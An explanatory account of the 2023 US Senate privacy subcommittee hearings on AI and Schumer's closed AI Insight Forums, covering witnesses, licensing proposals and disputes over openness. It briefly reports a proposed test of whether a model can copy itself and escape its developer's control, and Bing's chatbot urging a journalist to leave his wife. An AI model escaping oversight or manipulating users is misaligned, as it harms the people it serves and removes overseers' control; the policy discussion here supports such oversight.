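# The Senate Privacy Subcommittee's AI Hearings and Schumer's AI Insight Forums, 2023–2024

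## Two ways of studying AI in the Senate, May to August 2023

In 2023 the United States Senate studied artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, held public hearings in the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (the privacy subcommittee). Chuck Schumer of New York, the Democratic majority leader, brought executives, researchers and advocates together in nine closed meetings that he called AI Insight Forums. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced AI to get a government licence. Schumer and three colleagues published a policy report in May 2024 that took a different approach.

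### What a subcommittee and a majority leader can do

The Senate does most of its detailed work in committees, which divide into subcommittees with narrower subjects. The chair comes from the majority party, and the ranking member is the senior member from the minority party. Blumenthal chaired the privacy subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with Hawley as ranking member. Committees may hold hearings whether or not the Senate is in session, according to the Congressional Research Service guide *Hearings in the U.S. Senate*. The chair can call witnesses and put them under oath, and senators question them in public. The committee usually prints a record of the hearing, and members can use the testimony to draft a bill.

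A subcommittee cannot bring that bill to the Senate floor by itself. A draft from Blumenthal and Hawley would ordinarily have gone first to the full Judiciary Committee, chaired by Dick Durbin of Illinois. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Standing Committees' Rules on Legislative Activities and Executive Business* explains that a committee can report a bill, or send it to the full Senate, only when a majority of its members are physically present.

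After that, the bill waits for the majority leader to bring it up. The leader's power over the agenda rests mostly on custom. When several senators want to speak, the presiding officer calls on the leader first, so the leader normally makes the motion to take up a bill. A leader who dislikes a bill can choose not to bring it up. The leader also has some say over when committees meet. Once the Senate has sat for two hours, or after 2 p.m., most committees need the consent of both party leaders to meet while it is in session, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The privacy subcommittee's July hearing began at 3 p.m., after the 2 p.m. cutoff.

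### The hearings of 16 May and 25 July

Blumenthal opened the first hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released six months earlier. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches to read them. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript for the online publication Tech Policy Press, records the sworn testimony of three witnesses: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the technology's reliability. Thirteen senators questioned them because Blumenthal had opened the session to the whole Judiciary Committee.

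In his opening statement, before any senator had mentioned licensing, Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. He later gave Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana more detail, proposing a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety standards with specific tests (such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control), and audits by outside experts.

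Setting the threshold for a license is difficult, and Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on it. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to go by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted a licensing agency for more powerful future models and did not think the models of 2023 called for one. He also wanted to keep the heaviest rules off small companies and open-source developers, who publish their software for others to use and modify.

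Marcus wanted a cabinet-level organisation for AI. He modelled the licence on the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator. A developer would have to make a case that a system's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would review it. But he also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and of rules so burdensome that only large companies could meet them.

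Montgomery disagreed with Altman and Marcus about a dedicated regulator, as SecurityWeek reported. IBM favoured what she called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk was greatest, and none for the underlying technology. When Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether the country should have a new agency, she said she did not think so, and on licences she conceded only that some tools might need one. Cory Booker of New Jersey later got her to agree that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency, but her fuller answer was about having the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI, and she did not ask for a new body.

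The senators were also divided, but not along party lines. Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence, and wanted an agency that could put a company out of business. Peter Welch of Vermont, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill for a digital commission and said Congress could not keep up without one. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, also a Democrat, could not yet picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Hawley distrusted the idea of an agency because, he said, agencies usually fall under the control of the interests they regulate. He proposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies without waiting for the government to act. Blumenthal was wary too, and told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would outmanoeuvre them if they lacked money and scientific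 expertise.

At the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal announced that he had concluded the country needed some kind of regulatory agency that would fund research as well as enforce rules (Hendrix, 2023, second *Transcript*). He saw agreement forming on standards that included licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. Four days earlier the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed them but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

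Two of the three July witnesses backed both licensing and an agency. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, argued that Congress could not write every protection into a statute because nobody knew what rules the technology would need in two or three years, whereas an agency could adapt. A single agency could also represent the United States abroad. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, expected AI eventually to produce most of the country's economic output, and thought it absurd for such a technology to have no overall regulator. He also acknowledged the imbalance that had worried Blumenthal in May. By the figures he had seen, about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing general-purpose AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He proposed compulsory recall of systems that showed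 forbidden behaviour. A company that risked losing its product, and perhaps its business, would then have to spend its own money on understanding its systems.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did not go that far. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government specialists, and warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He said he was "very agnostic" about who should run the tests and would accept either a new agency or wider powers for existing ones. He worried more that the science of testing was immature, which could turn any regulator into a rubber stamp.

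Four of the six witnesses, Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell, supported a licence and a new agency. This is weak evidence of a wider consensus, because Blumenthal and Hawley had chosen the panels and nobody on either panel argued that Congress should leave the industry alone. Altman also ran a company that could afford to comply with licensing rules.

Hawley still put lawsuits first. Some weeks before the July hearing, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post. Blumenthal now connected lawsuits to his own remedy, a regulatory agency, saying that private lawsuits are a good check on an agency captured by its industry. The licensing framework the two senators announced in September included both.

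Hawley also complained that in his time in the Senate he had heard a lot of talk about big technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" towards putting serious legislation on the floor. The question was whether the leaders of both parties would act. On the Democratic side that meant Schumer, who had presented his own plan a month earlier.

### Schumer's speech of 21 June

Schumer had announced a push for AI legislation in April, before the first hearing, as CIO Dive noted. He later gave details of the plan in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* contains his prepared remarks, while CSIS (2023) contains the speech as delivered and the questions that followed.

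He offered a set of aims and a procedure. The aims were the SAFE Innovation Framework:

- **Security** covered foreign adversaries and domestic criminals, and also the livelihoods of workers whom AI might displace. Congress had been far too slow to help the losers from globalisation, Schumer said, and should not repeat the mistake.
- **Accountability** meant preventing companies from, for instance, tracking children or exploiting people with addictions, and seeing that writers and artists got credit and payment for their work.
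- **Foundations** meant democratic institutions, elections above all.
- **Explainability** meant that an ordinary user should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system had given one answer and not another.

Schumer put innovation ahead of all four, calling it his "north star". He valued safety in its own right, but also argued that innovation would stop if the public became frightened. His proposal on explainability came closest to a definite rule. He wanted to require companies to explain each answer to users without disclosing their algorithms. He did not mention a licence or a new regulator, both of which Altman had asked the Senate for five weeks earlier.

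Schumer's procedure was new. He argued that ordinary hearings, in which senators make opening statements and then take turns "asking questions five minutes at a time, on different issues", would not be enough. Congress had too little experience of legislating on AI, he said, and the technology would have changed by the time Congress acted on what it had learned. He planned instead to put developers, executives, scientists, workers, advocates and national security specialists, including sceptics, around a table to argue with one another and find common ground.

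Schumer named ten topics. The opening session would be about identifying the right questions, and the others would cover innovation; copyright and intellectual property; uses of AI and their risks; the workforce; national security; "doomsday scenarios"; AI's role in social life; transparency, explainability and alignment (getting systems to act as people intend); and privacy and liability.

The May hearing partly supports his criticism of hearings. With thirteen senators taking turns, the subject changed often. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee spent much of her time on songs in the style of Garth Brooks, and Graham allowed Altman one minute on the future of warfare. In July, only four senators asked questions, over several rounds, and the witnesses built on each other's answers at length. The Senate doesn't require five-minute turns, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee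 Hearings* explains that Senate rules set no limit on questioning and that some committees adopt their own. Blumenthal allowed seven minutes. A committee that wanted a longer conversation could therefore have had it in a hearing.

Schumer said he was not taking legislation away from the committees. They would remain the "key drivers" of the response to AI, and he had already asked their chairs to look for common ground with their Republican counterparts. Axios (2023) also reported that the chairs would still have to propose the bills. But when he delivered his remarks, Schumer said the chairs would develop proposals "once they hear from our forums", a phrase missing from his prepared text. That put the forums ahead of the committees. Schumer's timetable was a matter of months, while Blumenthal was saying by July that he wanted to start writing "real laws".

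To lead the effort, Schumer had formed a group of four senators, later known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. It consisted of himself, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four hosted the first forum in September, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Blumenthal and Hawley were not in the group, but Schumer named both in a longer list of senators whose help he wanted.

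### Oath, questions, record and open doors

Witnesses at both hearings swore to tell the truth, and a witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury. Schumer's plan did not include an oath. The oath made little difference to much of the testimony, because it is hard to commit perjury by giving an opinion about a future agency. It mattered more for factual statements, such as Altman's testimony that he held no equity in OpenAI. Hawley told Amodei that Google had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 per cent, and Amodei agreed that this sounded broadly correct.

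That exchange also depended on senators asking the questions. In a hearing, they can follow up when an answer is vague and send more questions in writing afterwards. Schumer wanted the experts to debate each other, and described the legislators' job as listening and learning. His format was better than a hearing for finding out where a developer and a trade unionist disagree, but worse for getting information that a guest would rather not volunteer.

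Senate committees must keep a transcript or recording of every meeting, including closed ones, unless a majority votes otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service. Blumenthal left the record open for additions for a week after the May hearing and two weeks after the July one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official page for the July hearing, has the published record and each witness's written testimony. Schumer promised nothing comparable in his speech.

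The two formats differ most in public access. Paragraph 5(b) of Rule XXVI of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* requires "each meeting of a committee, or any subcommittee thereof" to be open to the public, including hearings. A committee can close a meeting only for one of six listed reasons, such as protecting national security or trade secrets, and only after its members vote on the record in open session. A wish for franker conversation is not one of those reasons, so Blumenthal could not have closed the hearing to question Altman in private for that reason alone.

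Schumer could hold the forums in private because the open-meetings requirement in Rule XXVI applies only to committees and subcommittees, regardless of the subject or how many senators attend. His working group was neither; he had set it up himself. Senators often meet outside experts privately, and the rule as worded doesn't cover such meetings, whatever their size. The requirement to keep a transcript also applies to committees. Schumer did tell his audience at CSIS that "we intend to be an open process", but he was answering a question about how people could take part, and he went on to talk about inviting a broad range of groups. Senators who objected when he kept the public out in September could appeal to principle but had little basis for citing the open-meetings rule.

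## The licensing framework and the public hearing of 12 September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their own plan five days before Schumer's first forum. The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act (the licensing framework) was an outline of about 500 words for a law they had yet to write. The file that Blumenthal's office posted is dated 7 September 2023, and so is AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online database of AI laws and proposals. Kang (2023) reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, for The New York Times, that both senators described the plan in interviews that day. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, they announced it on 8 September.

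### The five parts

The first part of the framework would require licences for companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations like facial recognition. Altman had wanted licences only for future models, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-4.

These companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, they would also need programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing data, and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit any company that applied for a licence. It would also track the technology and its economic effects, including on jobs, and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff were meant to prevent the regulatory capture that Hawley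 feared.

The second part contains Hawley's preferred remedy, the lawsuit. The oversight body and private individuals could sue a company whose AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognised harm. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI. It would also directly ban some harms that had already appeared: sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

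The third part, on national security, calls for export controls and sanctions to stop advanced models and related hardware from reaching China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that commit gross human rights violations.

The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents.

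The framework's last part would protect consumers and children. A company using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected, who could ask for a human to review the decision. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and the law would set "strict limits" on generative AI involving children.

### What the two senators left open

Blumenthal and Hawley did not say how sophisticated a model has to be before its developer needs a licence, or who decides which situations are high-risk. They required a testing programme but set no result that a model must achieve. They did not say whether a company needs a licence before it trains a model or only before it releases one, whether the rules cover developers who give their models away, or whether a licensed company could use its licence as a defence if sued. They also left out the oversight body's budget and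 penalties. It is unclear whether that body could turn a company down. Companies must "register", which could mean only adding their names to a list, but the heading of that part refers to a licensing regime, and a licensing authority can normally refuse applicants.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also argued that before the government could license AI companies, someone had to define the safety, responsibility and harm that the companies were supposed to address. Anna Lenhart, who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, said in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) that it was refreshing to see senators act without waiting for "a series of insight forums", but she could not see how one body would have the expertise to oversee AI in cars, health care and housing.

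Some of this vagueness is normal in an outline, and Blumenthal said he had "no pride of authorship" and wanted criticism. But the definitions of those terms would determine how many companies the law covered and what it cost them, so agreeing with the framework in September 2023 did not commit anyone to much.

### Microsoft's case for a licence

The hearing on Tuesday 12 September was the subcommittee's third on AI that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript records a little over two and a quarter hours of discussion between seven senators and three sworn witnesses. The witnesses were Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI developers use; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. IBM and Google, which Kang named as opponents of a new oversight office, had no representative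 on the panel.

Smith supported the framework almost without reservation. He called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but said it would not be enough to deal with every problem. He said the new body should not take over drug approval from the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, so existing agencies would also need to learn to assess AI.

In his written statement, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) divided the industry into three layers. The top layer is applications, such as a bank's software for assessing loans, and he thought existing law was mostly enough for these. The middle layer is the models, and he wanted to license only the developers of the most capable ones, known as frontier models. The bottom layer is the data centres where those models run, and he wanted to license their operators too. An operator would have to meet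 security standards, know who its customers were, and be able to shut down an AI system that controlled something like a power grid.

Smith called that last ability a "safety brake" and credited the senators with recognising the need for it in their framework. The framework uses the phrase, but its examples are notice of automated decisions and a right to human review. These help a person whose loan application a computer has rejected, but would not stop a system that was malfunctioning on the electricity network. Smith was therefore endorsing something much more ambitious than the senators had written down.

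Microsoft also stood to gain, because it ran data centres and sold access to OpenAI's models, and Smith's plan would require developers of highly capable models to use licensed data centres. A smaller company might struggle to qualify as an operator and end up renting from a licensed one. After the hearing, GeekWire suggested to Smith that few companies could afford licensing. In *Microsoft president Brad Smith supports plan for AI safety brakes*, he agreed that a regime open to only a small number of companies would be "a huge step backwards", but did not say how to prevent it.

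### Ossoff's questions and the licensing of "GPT-12"

Jon Ossoff, who had questioned Altman about thresholds in May, said Congress would have to define what it was regulating. He asked whether the law would apply to whichever models were the most powerful at a given moment or to any model above a fixed level of capability. He also asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling access to it, or using it.

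Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and compared it to the certification of aircraft. Boeing builds a new plane, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that it is safe before United Airlines can fly it. He asked Ossoff to imagine a future model, "call it GPT-12", going through the same process. Put together with his written statement, and with OpenAI as the developer, his answers suggest roughly this sequence:

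1. OpenAI tells the oversight body when it starts a large training run and when the run ends, so that the body can follow the work as it might follow the building of a new airliner.
2. During development, OpenAI follows industry standards for training, checks the model for dangerous capabilities and passes further checkpoints on the way.
3. OpenAI's own staff and outside experts test the finished model.
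4. The oversight body certifies GPT-12 as safe and licenses its release.
5. Microsoft adds GPT-12 to its Office software. Ossoff asked about this case, and Smith indicated that the licence would belong to the model and not to Office. A high-risk application might need a licence of its own.
6. GPT-12 runs in a licensed data centre, and monitoring continues after release.

This is clearer than anything in the framework, but it differs from the framework in a way that nobody at the hearing remarked on. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote about licensing companies, much as a state licenses a bank, whereas certifying an aircraft means approving a product. A licensed OpenAI could release GPT-12 without further approval, provided it kept up its four programmes. If products had to be certified, it would have to wait for a decision on GPT-12 itself, and probably on GPT-13 as well.

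Smith admitted that he could not say where the threshold should be. He said that a model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, but there would be only a handful like it to regulate because they were so expensive to create. A university researcher, however, might build a small open-source model that did only four things well, one of which might be helping to design the next pandemic virus. A threshold based on size or cost would exclude the smaller model, while one based on danger would cover it only if somebody had tested it, and the researcher might not know that it needed testing.

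The comparison with aircraft has another weakness. Smith himself wrote in his statement that frontier models are so complex that developers can find the limits of their capabilities only in practice, for example through controlled releases to users. If he is right, no inspector could fully certify GPT-12 before release, because some of the necessary information would emerge only afterwards.

Hawley had already raised a case of this kind. Microsoft let children as young as 13 use its Bing chatbot, and Hawley asked Smith to promise to raise the age. Hawley reminded him that in February the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith answered that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system, that Microsoft had not foreseen such a use, and that it had fixed the problem by the next day. He added that technology needs real users. Hawley replied that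 he did not want any children to be Microsoft's "guinea pig". Smith said that he was not asking for trust, and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet, and Smith did not promise to raise the age.

A licence might have forced Microsoft to test the chatbot for longer, but an examiner might not have thought to test a two-hour conversation about somebody's marriage. Aviation has a milder form of the same problem. Blumenthal mentioned Boeing's 737 MAX as a case in which other countries looked to the United States to approve the redesign after the plane crashed, but the FAA had also approved the original design. Certification still makes flying much safer, but it depends on decades of experience with how planes fail, and in 2023 nobody had that kind of experience with AI.

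### Dally's alternative

Dally favoured a different test for licensing. When Ossoff asked him what should require a licence, he said it depended on the application. A model that chooses a medical procedure can do serious harm, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste power and leave people uncomfortable. He thought the government could regulate the use of models but would find it hard to regulate their creation, because even a very large model fits on a big USB drive and people can train one in a data centre anywhere in the world. He also thought strict American rules would send the best developers abroad.

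Dally's support for licensing was also weaker in his spoken testimony than in his written testimony. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements". At the hearing he said that they "could be", when necessary. He also defined frontier models as future systems far beyond anything then available, and excluded the current versions of ChatGPT by name, so a law for frontier models as he defined them would not have applied to any product then on sale.

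Licensing by use works well for a hospital or a bank, which is easy to locate and already has a regulator. It doesn't help with Smith's example of a pandemic virus, because someone who wants to make one won't apply for a licence. But Dally's point about the USB drive also counts against Smith, because a licence to deploy does nothing about a copied model. Nor does it cover a model that a developer trains and uses only internally. Ossoff asked how any of this could work without international law and without monitoring the world's data traffic to an inconceivable degree. Hartzog shared his worry about surveillance and said there were limits to what anyone would ever know. Smith expected like-minded governments to coordinate first, and noted that banks have long had to identify their customers, with imperfect but useful results.

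NVIDIA and Microsoft disagreed most sharply over the framework's section on exports. Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology, where the United States limits the sale of certain "chokepoint" technologies. Dally answered that AI had no chokepoint. If customers could not buy chips from NVIDIA, he said, they would buy them elsewhere, programmers would start writing software for the rival chips, and the United States would lose its lead. Smith said he understood the argument that somebody else would make the sale anyway, but that abuse of other people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". This was easier for Smith to say because Microsoft, as he had just told Hawley, made only 1.5 per cent of its revenue in China, while NVIDIA's business was selling the chips.

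### Half measures and baby steps

Hartzog, the only witness who did not work for a technology company, thought most AI policy proposals were too weak. He called transparency, bias reduction, ethical principles, audits and certifications "half measures". When Mazie Hirono asked what a half measure was, Smith said only that someone would have to define it. Hartzog later defined it as a measure that is necessary but not sufficient, gives lawmakers the illusion of having done enough, and leaves the industry's financial incentives unchanged.

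Much of the framework fits that description, including the audits, the disclosures and the four programmes that a licensed company would run. Hartzog nevertheless praised the senators for combining many tools, and he supported licensing. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) argued that a licence makes a company prove itself worthy of trust before it enters the market. The company then has to show that its system is safe, and the public no longer has to show that it is dangerous. That argument works only if the oversight body can refuse a licence and if having a testing programme is not enough to qualify for one.

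Hartzog also wanted Congress to ask whether some systems should exist at all. He would have banned emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places, and imposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on the companies that build and use AI. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework used facial recognition as an example of something to license, but Hartzog thought it could never be safe.

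John Kennedy thought the Senate should attempt much less. He said most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life better if it didn't make it worse first. He thought they were not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose", and would probably take baby steps. He and Brian Schatz of Hawaii had a bill that would give consumers the right to know when a machine had generated what they were seeing and who owned the machine. All three witnesses broadly accepted telling consumers that content was machine-generated, but they had reservations about identifying the machine's owner, partly because it might end anonymous political speech. Hawley also introduced a narrow bill that day, with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and two other senators, against deceptive AI content in elections.

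In his opening statement, Blumenthal said he hoped to "achieve legislation" by the end of 2023. He had told the news site CTInsider only that he wanted a detailed proposal ready for Congress by then, Inside Privacy noted. Smith guessed in his interview with GeekWire that some legislation might begin to move in 2024. Blumenthal missed his deadline. In September 2024, AGORA's copy of the framework was still the outline from a year earlier, and Hendrix recorded that the subcommittee was still holding hearings on AI oversight.

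### Remarks about the next day's forum

Smith was due at Schumer's first forum the following morning, and the two senators who had invited him to testify spoke about the forum very differently. Hawley had already told Kang that he was disappointed it would be neither public nor "a real hearing". When his turn to question Smith came, Hawley began by thanking him for answering questions in front of the press and anyone else who wanted to watch, and said "that's the way that this ought to be done". He then spent much of his time on subjects that Smith would probably not have chosen, including children's data, jobs lost to automation and Microsoft's research centres in China. Smith couldn't answer everything and promised to send several details later. The printed hearing record includes his written replies to Hawley.

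Blumenthal had opened the hearing by thanking Schumer for his support. He said he welcomed Schumer's forum because anything that helped educate senators was good, and he described the two efforts as complementary. He also hoped some of its participants would agree to appear before the subcommittee, and said he would invite "more than a few of them".

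## The closed forum of 13 September 2023 and the objections to it

Schumer's first forum met on 13 September 2023 in the Senate's Kennedy Caucus Room. He invited all 100 senators, and by his count more than 60 came. He closed the meeting to the public and the press, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from senators and guests who spoke to reporters as they left.

### The guests

CDIA, a trade association for credit-reporting companies, used news accounts to compile a list of 22 guests. Ten ran or had co-founded technology companies: Elon Musk (Tesla and X), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jensen Huang (NVIDIA), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Alex Karp (Palantir), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) and Jack Clark (Anthropic). Two more, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, had run Microsoft and Google. The list also included the heads of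 the film and aerospace industries' trade associations.

Three of the other eight led unions: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild. Maya Wiley and Janet Murguía ran civil rights organisations. Tristan Harris and Rumman Chowdhury led non-profit groups concerned with technology's effects on society, and Deborah Raji studied algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley. Raji was the only academic, according to the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). She told the reporters that the organisers had tried to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be".

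Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had testified to the privacy subcommittee the day before, is missing from the list of 22. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, had named Nadella as Microsoft's guest in *Sen. Schumer to host Musk, Zuckerberg and other tech CEOs*. But Smith is among the 31 names on the official list, which the Senate AI Working Group published eight months later in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Each of the nine extra people belonged to the same organisation as one of the 22, as Smith did with Nadella and Nick Clegg of Meta did with Zuckerberg. Smith therefore almost certainly attended, but probably as Nadella's companion and without a speaking slot of his own.

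### Three minutes each

Schumer told the senators their job was to "listen and learn", according to the prepared text in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*. Each guest then had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado said there were several rounds of three-minute speeches and that the guests argued with one another.

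The other senators could not ask questions. *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, quotes Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complaining that the guests had a round table to themselves and "all of the senators are to sit there and ask no questions". Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), which followed all nine meetings for Tech Policy Press, also reported that the organisers allowed no questions.

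Schumer's best-known result was a show of hands. In remarks that Senate Democrats published, he said all the guests raised their hands when he asked whether AI regulation required the government's involvement. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, gave Michigan Public the same account. But the question was so broad that people who disagreed about almost every actual rule could have said yes. Altman, who had asked the Senate for licences in May, and Krishna, who opposed them, both raised their hands. Krishna thought licences would favour large, well-funded companies already in the market, and the part of his speech that IBM released in advance included the line "We should not create a licensing regime for AI".

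Much of the rest comes from one attendee, who described the speeches to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) for *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* and asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules. According to this attendee, Musk and Schmidt raised the risk that AI could threaten human existence, Zuckerberg talked about whether companies should release their models openly, and Krishna opposed licences. The attendee also reported broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. If that is right, this agreement was more useful than the show of hands, since the licensing framework also relied on audits, but nobody recorded who supported what. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* observed that early reports and leaks concentrated on the famous guests.

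The guests disagreed about whether to create a new agency, though it is unknown how many took each side. Miller reported that some wanted one and others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Schumer said afterwards that this was among the biggest questions still to answer. Musk told reporters that a regulator was likely but also said that Congress was not ready to make rules, according to The Washington Times (2023). Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, whose chamber would also have to pass any bill, had already said the country did not need an AI agency.

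### Hawley's three objections

Hawley refused to go in. He stayed outside with reporters and called the forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He had at least three complaints, and some could be valid even if others were not.

He objected first that the public could not watch. Schumer could have dealt with this by opening the doors.

Hawley also objected to companies advising the Senate on how to regulate them, asking why Congress would invite monopolists to "give Congress tips on how to help them make more money". In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), he said technology companies had done the same with social media, and he dismissed the union and civil rights guests as a way of making the event look better. Opening the forum to the public would not have resolved this objection, which also applies to Hawley's own hearings. At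 his hearing the day before, Microsoft recommended a licensing system from which it might benefit. But Hawley was able to question Smith there about children using Bing, which he could not have done at the forum.

Hawley's third complaint was that the forum would produce no law. He said in Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* that executives liked regulation as a concept but balked at specific proposals, and that Schumer had not brought a single significant technology bill to the floor in two years. Blumenthal was friendlier to the forum but agreed that it "is not designed to produce legislation", telling Communications Daily that "our subcommittee will produce legislation". John Kennedy doubted that either would, saying Congress had not passed a meaningful online privacy law in his seven years in the Senate. Schumer still promised legislation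 within months. A year later Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was still an outline, so Hawley's complaint could fairly be made about their work too.

Young thought the criticism of the guest list was unhelpful and challenged Hawley and Warren to name the people they would add. The request was reasonable, since the list already included unions and civil rights groups.

### Warren and Blackburn

Warren, a member of Schumer's leadership team, attended the forum. Beforehand, she told the Washington Examiner that billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress could do it in public. She did not object to hearing from executives, but she said the Senate already had a way to do that, "It's called a hearing," in which witnesses sometimes swore an oath and senators asked hard questions.

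Warren also wanted to ask Musk about claims that he had limited the Ukrainian military's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service. She had called for an investigation into the claims the day before, but she could not question him at the forum. Starlink had little to do with AI policy, and a chair might have steered her away from it at a hearing too, but nobody there could have stopped her from asking. Her own alternative to the forum was a bill with Lindsey Graham to create a technology regulator with licensing powers.

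Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, thanked Schumer for organising the event but objected to its secrecy. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum* (2023), she said Congress had "always conducted its business in the sunshine". This is untrue, since senators regularly meet outsiders in private, and the working group had given the whole Senate a classified briefing on AI that summer. But the forum was much larger and more formal than an ordinary private meeting, and Schumer meant it to lay the groundwork for legislation. Blackburn could fairly argue that the public should see such an event even though the rules did not require it.

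Senators did not divide over the closed forum by party or by their opinion of big companies. Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who is usually as hostile to large corporations as Warren, saw nothing wrong with a private exchange of ideas. Ted Cruz of Texas, a Republican who was investigating Meta and Google, thought Warren's objection odd. Durbin, the Judiciary Committee's chair, said he generally preferred open meetings but found this one useful because it was informal, and he hoped it would lead to more open ones. Cantwell did not understand why Schumer had closed the forum but called the day helpful.

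### Schumer's defence

Schumer justified the format by saying that the guests spoke to one another "unvarnished" and that a large part of the Senate learned something. Confino (2023) reports in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* that he also compared the format with the making of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to fund American semiconductor manufacturing.

There is little evidence that closing the forum made the guests more candid. The remarks that leaked closely resemble what they were saying outside the room. Musk warned reporters that AI might kill everyone, Zuckerberg praised open models, and IBM had sent out Krishna's remarks before he spoke. Franker comments may have stayed secret, but the chief executives were speaking in front of rivals, union leaders and more than 60 senators, which probably discouraged candor.

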